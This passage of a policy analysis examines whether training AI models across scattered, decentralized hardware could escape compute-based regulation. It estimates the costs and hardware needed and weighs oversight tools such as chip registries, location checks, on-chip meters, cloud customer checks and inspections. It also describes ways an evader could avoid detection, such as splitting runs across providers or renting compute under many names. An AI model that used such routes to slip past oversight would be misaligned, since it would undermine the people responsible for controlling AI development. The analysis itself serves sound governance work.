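The available hardware also limits how long such growth could last. Sevilla estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute if runs also became longer. At 20-fold growth a year, training compute would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Sevilla concludes that the current growth could last three to six years, which makes sense only if the limit itself rises about fivefold a year.

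The two trends also can't plausibly continue for five and a half years, because the frontier would then reach about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP. A run of that size would take a billion H100s 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. Sevilla doesn't expect decentralized runs to catch up this decade.

### Could the frontier slow down?

Scattered runs could catch up more easily if the frontier slowed, and there are reasons to expect that it will. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks this trend could end around 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* also estimates that, with present technology, moving data between chips would make three-month runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP inefficient. If the largest runs are already at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, they could reach that level within a year.

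Money may run short too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world economic output. Leading developers have recently increased their computing power about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they have most of those chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production.

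Most of these limits would also affect scattered runs. Slow connections make it harder to move data, and a shortage of chips would raise prices for everyone. An open network would benefit mainly if the big companies stopped scaling up because larger runs were no longer worth the cost, since chips might then become cheap. A treaty that capped the supervised projects would also give an evader a fixed level to catch up to.

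### Where would the hardware come from?

Sevilla looks at the largest volunteer project, the largest cryptocurrency network and the world's stock of AI chips.

Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second by Sevilla's figures, about twice the number Long uses. Over 100 days, that comes to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3. This assumes that the volunteers could sustain the peak for all 100 days and that their machines would be as good at training a model as at simulating proteins. After the sixfold penalty, that total would be worth about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a data center, and the penalty would probably be larger for a network of two million devices than for one of 10,000 nodes.

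Bitcoin shows how much hardware a network can attract by paying for it. Sevilla estimates the value of its equipment in two steps:

- The network performs about 943 exahashes per second (943 × 10^18 attempts at the puzzle that miners compete to solve).
- Providing one exahash per second costs a large mining company about $30 million, including buildings and power equipment.

The total is $28 billion, or roughly $30 billion. That would pay for an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Dividing by six gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so an AI network as valuable as Bitcoin's might produce a model as good as Grok 4. The comparison is generous because an AI network would have to buy all its hardware from scratch.

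The world's stock of AI chips is much larger than either. Sevilla put it at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. A few months later, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and that around 16 million of these were probably running. Computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a rate that would put total sales at roughly 40 million by autumn 2026.

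These totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It includes chips that have gone out of use and leaves out gaming cards, so volunteers' home computers would add to the totals.

Very little of this stock is available to a new network. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The leading AI labs used less than half of the world's running chips, but most of the others were probably busy with work such as recommending posts, generating video or running open-weight models. GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI expects a shortage if current trends continue. A shortage would make it harder to build a network on other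 people's idle chips.

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP would take

Suppose a developer wants to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). If H100s achieve 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, the number needed in one place is

10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

(At 8-bit precision, with the chips doing useful work half the time, it would be about 12,000.) With the sixfold penalty, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about 175,000 H100s to train an equally good model.

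Epoch AI prices an H100 at $25,000, which puts the chips at $730 million for the centralized run and $4.4 billion for the scattered one. Servers, buildings and power equipment roughly double these costs. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, for example, cost $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each.

| Compute of an equally good centralized run | H100s in one place | H100s across 10,000 nodes | Price of the scattered chips | Share of chips sold by end of 2025 |
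|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 18,000 | $0.4 billion | 0.1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 175,000 | $4.4 billion | 0.9% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 146,000 | 880,000 | $22 billion | 4% |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (possible frontier in late 2026) | 1.5 million | 8.8 million | $220 billion | 44% |

A scattered run at the 10^26 level would thus need less than 1 percent of the world's chips. Google could replace that many quickly, since its supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a scattered run to match today's frontier would need more chips than everyone except the five largest owners had at the end of 2025.

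Renting is cheaper than buying for a single run. Cruz gives a price of $50 an hour for eight B200s, which works out to about $2.80 an hour for the computing power of one H100. At that rate, the centralized run would cost about $200 million and the scattered one $1.2 billion. The latter is 500 times the cost of Covenant-72B and eight times what the startups in this field had raised by mid-2025.

These estimates leave out experiments. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A latecomer can copy published methods, so it needs fewer experiments, but Macrocosmos still ran hundreds of small ones before Orion-100B.

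The sixfold penalty may also be too low, given how much quality Horoi and colleagues' models lost with only 128 replicas.

### Ten thousand nodes would be too small

Dividing 175,000 H100s among 10,000 nodes gives each about 18. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 900 billion parameters. Its training state would take almost 15 terabytes, but 18 H100s have 1.4 terabytes of memory, so no node could hold a replica.

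Using fewer, larger sites would reduce the cost of the chips, because under Epoch AI's rule the penalty falls as the number of replicas falls. If each replica had the minimum of 183 H100s, the run would need about 540 sites and 100,000 H100s in total, with a penalty of 3.4. The chips would cost $2.5 billion instead of $4.4 billion, but every site would be a small data center worth millions of dollars.

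Mixture-of-experts models make the memory problem worse. Marin's model needs memory for all 535 billion parameters, although it computes with only 23 billion of them at any moment.

The nodes could instead split the model's layers among themselves, but the largest model trained this way for any length of time, Pluralis-8B, used about 1/4,000 of 10^26 FLOP.

### Who could afford it, and who would want to?

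Large AI companies have the hardware but little reason to scatter it over the internet. At the end of 2025, the five developers that Epoch AI tracks each used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s, so any of them could have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on at most 5 percent of its chips.

The size of the largest AI data center has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. Owners plan sites three times as large by early 2028. At 8-bit precision, Colossus 2 could perform 5 × 10^27 operations in well under 100 days, so its owner does not need thousands of small sites.

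Open networks have a motive to catch up but lack the money. During Covenant-72B's training, the active nodes had the computing power of about 440 H100s. A scattered 10^26 run would need 400 times as much, and the network would have to outbid companies that want the same chips. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.2 billion every 11 days.

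The motive is also weaker than it may seem. People who want a good open model can often get one more cheaply in other ways, such as by using donated compute, as Marin does. Companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An open network would have to offer something these models don't, such as shared ownership or independence from any one company.

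An evader who scatters a training run to keep it secret needs more hardware. At the 10^26 level, a run scattered across 10,000 nodes costs about $3.7 billion more in chips than a centralized one, which rules out almost everyone except governments and very large companies.

Governments can often get chips even when others try to stop them. Smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and almost four times what the scattered 10^26 run would need. Trade data suggest that more than $3 billion worth of chips came through Malaysia.

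This shows that large numbers of chips can get past export controls. It is weaker evidence that anyone could hide a training run, because the buyers didn't have to scatter the chips or keep them secret from their own government. China also builds large data centers openly. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, which would make it equivalent to nearly 80,000 H100s. A government with sites like that would scatter a run only if inspectors were watching those sites.

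### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Catching up with the frontier gets more expensive every year, although matching any particular model gets cheaper. The cost of the largest training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, and Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold saving each year from better algorithms. Hardware is also improving, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, the rental cost of the scattered 10^26 run would fall from $1.2 billion to about $19 million after three years and little more than $1 million after five.

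If decentralized runs keep growing fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier, they will not catch up, and frontier runs will still use at least 1,000 times as much compute. But relative to a fixed target such as Grok 4, they would gain by a factor of 15 a year, fivefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms. They would match Grok 4 after about 2.6 years, or 3.2 years with the sixfold penalty. With the penalty, it would take about four years if their compute grew only threefold a year, and about eight if only algorithms improved.

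Covenant-72B is a reason to think that this is too optimistic. Its training began 26 months after the release of Llama 2 70B, which used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At threefold a year, better algorithms should have cut the compute needed to match Llama 2 70B to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B used six times that much. Part of the difference could come from the inefficiency of decentralized training or from a less refined recipe than the leading companies use. Developers also keep many of their best methods secret, so an open network may not benefit from all the progress included in the threefold estimate. If decentralized runs gain by a factor of 15 a year, a one-time sixfold disadvantage adds less than a year to the delay. But a network that benefits from only part of each year's progress would fall further behind each year.

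The treaty draft's restrictions on algorithm research could slow the fall in compute requirements, but they could not undo methods researchers have already published.

Sevilla expects efficiency gains to keep decentralized runs from trailing very far behind the frontier. Sevilla also concludes that if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centers, it can reach only models that need more compute than decentralized projects can manage. On current evidence, decentralized projects can manage far less compute than frontier runs use. Covenant-72B used a 200th of the compute at which California's and New York's rules begin to apply.

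Someone who wants a capable model outside the rules could also download an open-weight model and train it further, which takes much less compute than pretraining. This further training can use reinforcement learning, the kind of training that scattered machines handle best. INTELLECT-2 didn't clearly improve the model it started from, so nobody has yet shown that this works well over the internet. If it does, the capability of the best models trained on scattered machines would depend more on the open-weight models people can already download than on how much hardware a network can assemble. A consolidation regime could stop new releases but not recall old ones, which is presumably why the treaty draft also limits further training of existing models.

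## What could overseers still see and control?

Anyone who spreads a training run across many sites still needs chips, which other people have to make, sell, house and maintain. Spreading the run out makes each site smaller but changes little else. Searching for large sites therefore becomes much less useful, but tracking chips, money and people loses less of its value.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how one government could check another's promises about AI. Most of them work at the research organization RAND. The inspecting side has to establish four things:

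- Developers used their declared compute in the way they said.
- That use followed the rules.
- Known data centers did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

Scattering compute mostly weakens the fourth check. That is a serious problem, because a violator will choose whichever check is easiest to beat. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 90 percent of the time and the fourth only 20 percent, a violator has about a 20 percent chance of being caught.

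### What becomes harder to see

Satellite images, including infrared ones that show waste heat, can help find a large data center. A few servers in an ordinary building don't stand out in the same way. Even for large sites, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Electricity use is another clue. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and utilities already meter demand like that. But overseers can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by metering alone, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this kind of monitoring. The 175,000 H100s in the earlier example of a scattered 10^26 run would draw about 220 megawatts in total, far more than an equally good centralized run would need. But that demand would be spread across thousands of sites, none of which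 would use a remarkable amount.

Cloud companies can see more than utilities can. Their billing systems record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. The companies can also use software to guess what the chips are doing from their power use, traffic and memory activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. However, each provider sees only its own machines, and the classifiers are less accurate when a run extends over several providers. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to evade detection.

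Cluster registration has a similar gap, because a register contains only what owners declare. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts connected sites as one cluster, but someone would still have to discover that the sites are connected.

Internet providers might be able to detect decentralized training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the same institute as Scher, examines which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI. He suggests asking providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but accepts that competent adversaries might evade detection. Traffic monitoring looks like one of the weaker options, since low-communication training was invented to reduce traffic. It would also mean monitoring the connections of many people who have nothing to do with AI.

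### Chip registries

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is, ideally from the factory until someone destroys it. Scattering the chips doesn't remove them from the registry. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of tracking to remain useful even if developers split training across relatively small clusters.

A handful of factories make nearly all new chips, so Barnett considers them much easier to track than chips that manufacturers have already sold. Cumulative sales had probably reached the equivalent of 40 million H100s by autumn 2026. If that total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before then will make up less than 40 percent of it after one year and about 15 percent after two. But the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. A registry that omitted 0.5 percent of the 40 million would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents untracked, enough for the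 scattered 10^26 run if one party controlled them all.

Inspectors wouldn't have to count every chip to notice a loss like that. They could pick chips at random from the registry and ask the owners to produce them. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The scattered run would use 175,000 chips, about 0.44 percent of 40 million. Checking 680 chips at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. For a given missing share, the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips exist.

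This works only if the list is complete, owners can't substitute one chip for another, and inspectors can get into every site, including military ones. One missing chip proves little, because owners lose and scrap hardware for innocent reasons. The calculation also covers only chips that have left their registered place, so an owner who keeps them there and uses them in an unapproved run would pass the check.

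Chips smuggled before the registry began might never appear on it. Gaming cards would be missing too, unless governments extended the registry to millions of private owners. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine their technical methods, which focus on AI chips. But runs that rely on consumer cards have so far been tiny.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

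A registry would be easier to maintain if chips could report where they are. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. Slow networks can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as the key stays secret. This is enough to tell which part of the world a chip is in, and often which country, but not which building.

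In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, company statements and location signals. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

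The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he backed the measures on 3 December (Faisal, 2026; Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress still had to release the final text and vote on it.

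At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

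These measures would do more to curb smuggling than to control scattered training. They apply to chips abroad, so they wouldn't affect a contributor with a server in Texas. A location check also doesn't show what a chip is computing. If every contributor to a run had bought their chips legally and kept them in a permitted country, all the chips would pass. The measures would help oversight indirectly, by reducing the number of chips that end up where nobody can count them.

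The other two bills would restrict the supply of chips, and a developer can't make up for chips it lacks by scattering the ones it has. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centers. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

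### Meters inside the chip

The most direct solution would be for each chip to count its own operations. Because the counter would move with the chip, it would work as well in a garage as in a data center.

One design that Ansari describes would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and the chip would need a new license to continue once the allowance ran out. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add less than 0.5 percent to the H100's 80 billion. Overseers also wouldn't need to add up a training run's computing across many owners, because they could limit how much any chip computes without a license.

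Nobody has built a working prototype. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they wouldn't stop an owner from changing the figures. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips.

Security is the hardest part. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with little money broke the hardware security of leading companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. A system that can switch off chips remotely is also dangerous if the wrong people control it, so some designs require several parties to approve any shutdown.

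### Customer checks at cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, and overseers can ask cloud companies to verify who these customers are, who ultimately owns them and what they want the chips for. Banks already do similar checks under "know your customer" rules. Biden's revoked executive order included identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers.

Providers can also add up each customer's use without looking at its data or code. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, H100s need about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. A provider could send a warning when a customer reaches, say, a tenth of that. The inefficiency of scattered training makes this monitoring easier, since an equally good run over 10,000 nodes would take around 420 million chip-hours.

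This kind of monitoring fails if customers use several providers and nobody combines the records. Kryś and colleagues think overseers might recognize a divided run from the amount of data its parts exchange and the internet addresses they contact, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They also say work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. Information sharing would have to cross borders to be effective, and it would not cover hardware that developers own.

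Decentralized runs add another difficulty because many real customers can each rent a share of the compute. Covenant-72B's contributors could each have rented one server under their own names, and no customer's total would have looked unusual. The run was easy to find anyway because Covenant AI advertised it. Customer checks would have helped mainly to identify the contributors.

### Following the money

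A scattered 10^26 run would cost about $1.2 billion in rent or $4.4 billion in chips, and spending that much usually leaves records. Investigators can compare a company's chip purchases, electricity bills, rent and payroll with the work it says it does. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

Financial investigators need access to bank and company records, often in several countries. Forged documents can mislead them, and Barnett points out that smuggled chips may not show up in financial or supply-chain records. A government running its own secret project would also control many of the records that could expose it, so financial investigation is much more promising against companies than against states.

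In networks that pay in cryptocurrency, participants may be known only by their IDs. Lidin and colleagues could count the IDs that took part in training Covenant-72B but not the people behind them. An investigator would have to link those IDs to their owners, for instance through the companies that rented them servers.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the staff who built and maintained the data centers.

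The formula for missing chips also shows why the number of people involved matters. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one would speak up would be 95 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. But people don't decide independently. A government could select loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families, and then even a large group might keep quiet.

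Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make employees more likely to report violations. Governments could offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, which makes it harder for an employer to silence them. Inspectors could also show employees, in confidence, what the employer has declared, because technicians can't report a false declaration if they have never seen it.

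In 2025, US senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. It is not among the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to add to the defense package.

Spreading training across more sites may make whistleblowing more effective, since it usually involves more landlords, technicians and suppliers. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowing could work even against a network of thousands of consumer devices, because so many people would be involved. This assumes that those people know what they are taking part in, but someone who maintains a few servers may not know which model the servers are training.

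Automation, by contrast, can reduce the number of potential witnesses, because AI agents can take over engineering work that used to require a team. Prime Intellect, for example, used more than 2,000 agents to rewrite a program. People still have to install and repair the machines.

Inspectors can also interview staff, who may contradict each other even if none of them wants to reveal anything. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries would have to trust what larger ones told them.

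### Short-notice inspections

An inspection can show whether the chips are really there and whether anyone has tampered with them, which records can't. But owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) therefore criticizes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 for letting "periodic" audits count as a security measure. Rehman wants visits to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because the bill's wording would allow random visits without requiring them.

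The same version gives the Commerce Department up to a year before it must require any mechanism. A 100-day training run could start and finish in that time, or between two annual audits.

Inspectors also have to know where to go. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues gives them continuous access to declared facilities, but they would still have to find the undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues expect inspections to become less useful as decentralized training improves, because inspectors will have to search more sites, and smaller ones. Many would be private offices or homes, where inspectors in most democracies need a warrant and therefore some evidence.

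Nodes in a scattered run must exchange updates, so each needs an address to send them to. If investigators find one node through a tip or a payment, its records may lead them to others, a weakness that a single hidden building doesn't have. In Covenant-72B, every node downloaded the others' updates from accounts at a single cloud company.

### Counting memory as well as computing power

Limits on unregistered clusters are usually based on computing power. That works when the danger comes from one big cluster, but in a DiLoCo-type run each site contributes only a small part of the computing power and still has to hold the whole model. One response Barnett suggests is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters.

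At 16 bytes per parameter, a memory limit of 1 terabyte would rule out complete replicas of models with more than about 62 billion parameters. A limit on computing power alone can't do this reliably, because chips of similar speed, such as the H100 and the H200, have different amounts of memory.

A memory limit would also affect ordinary users. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around 1 terabyte, so a business would exceed the limit just by running one of them. Overseers would have to register many such businesses or find a way to confirm that they weren't training anything.

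Memory limits are also less effective against pipeline training, in which no node holds the whole model. This method is much less proven at scale, but overseers who relied on memory limits would have to keep tracking its progress.

If memory limits weren't enough, Barnett would extend monitoring to smaller clusters, which he admits would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A threshold much lower than the draft treaty's 16 H100s would cover university departments, small companies and eventually hobbyists. Baker and colleagues prefer to focus on projects with thousands of chips, partly to limit government overreach. They warn that verification without safeguards could expose trade secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

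### Stopping a run

Once overseers have found a run, their options depend on who owns the hardware. If a single company owns it, spreading the run across several data centers hardly weakens a regulator's control, because the company still has managers, bank accounts and a legal address. The regulator can order it to stop and fine it if it doesn't.

Today's open networks depend on coordinators, validators and storage providers, and a court could order any of these to stop. If developers remove these dependencies, authorities could still act against individual contributors or ban the exchanges and payments that make contributing worthwhile, but the rest of the network could keep running.

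The options against another state are political. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, an end to sharing the benefits of AI and, at the extreme, cyber or physical attacks. When the evidence is unclear, they recommend starting with milder steps, such as asking for an explanation, investigating one site more closely or demanding a temporary pause.

Overseers would have to act before training ends. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may need only a few to run. Its owner can also copy it, and nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Under a consolidation regime, a fine imposed a year later would therefore come too late.

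Export controls work earlier, by limiting the hardware a developer can assemble. Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay relevant and suggest extending them to memory performance and the fast connections inside each server, which even a decentralized run needs within each replica.

### How worried should policymakers be?

Transformer argued in 2025 that fears about losing track of frontier training were overstated because few companies own enough chips for such training, governments can follow their purchases, and cloud companies know who rents a lot of compute. It added that secret sites would need large fiber projects that are easy to notice.

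The argument about fiber is much weaker now, because Google DeepMind has since trained a model across four regions over links that companies can get from existing networks, and Covenant-72B's contributors connected over the internet. The argument about ownership remains much stronger, because five companies owned most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, and INTELLECT-2 showed that strangers' machines could do most of the work in such training.

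Kryś and colleagues are more worried, mainly about developers who divide a run among cloud providers to stay below a threshold. This can happen even when ownership is concentrated, because a dozen companies may own the chips while thousands of customers rent them. A government that knows the owners knows only whom to ask about the customers. How useful the answers are depends on whether the companies check their customers and combine their records. Transformer proposed a government program for such sharing, so the two sides disagree more about how safe the situation is without a program than about whether to have one.

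*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models this question and finds that scattered hardware could undermine rules based on clusters. It recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on both memory and computing power.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, considers it unrealistic to govern compute as such. This is hard to dispute for computers in general, since there are billions of them and people use them for everything. But most of the proposals here concern a few types of chip from a few factories, and the United States already restricts their export. Some chips are smuggled despite those restrictions, but that doesn't show that the restrictions have no effect.

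Mueller's position gets stronger as training a dangerous model takes less compute. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and accepts that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even at the low end of that range, the delay before chips have reliable meters is a problem. Ansari's shortest estimate for that delay is five and a half years, by which time a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.4 × 10^23, half of what Covenant-72B used.

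Baker and colleagues would use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. They don't expect it to keep a fixed capability out of reach forever. If preparing defenses took longer than expected, governments could slow chip production or restrict research on algorithms, though either step would have considerable drawbacks. Scattered training threatens this plan less than it would a permanent ban, because overseers only have to find the runs close to the frontier, not every small one.
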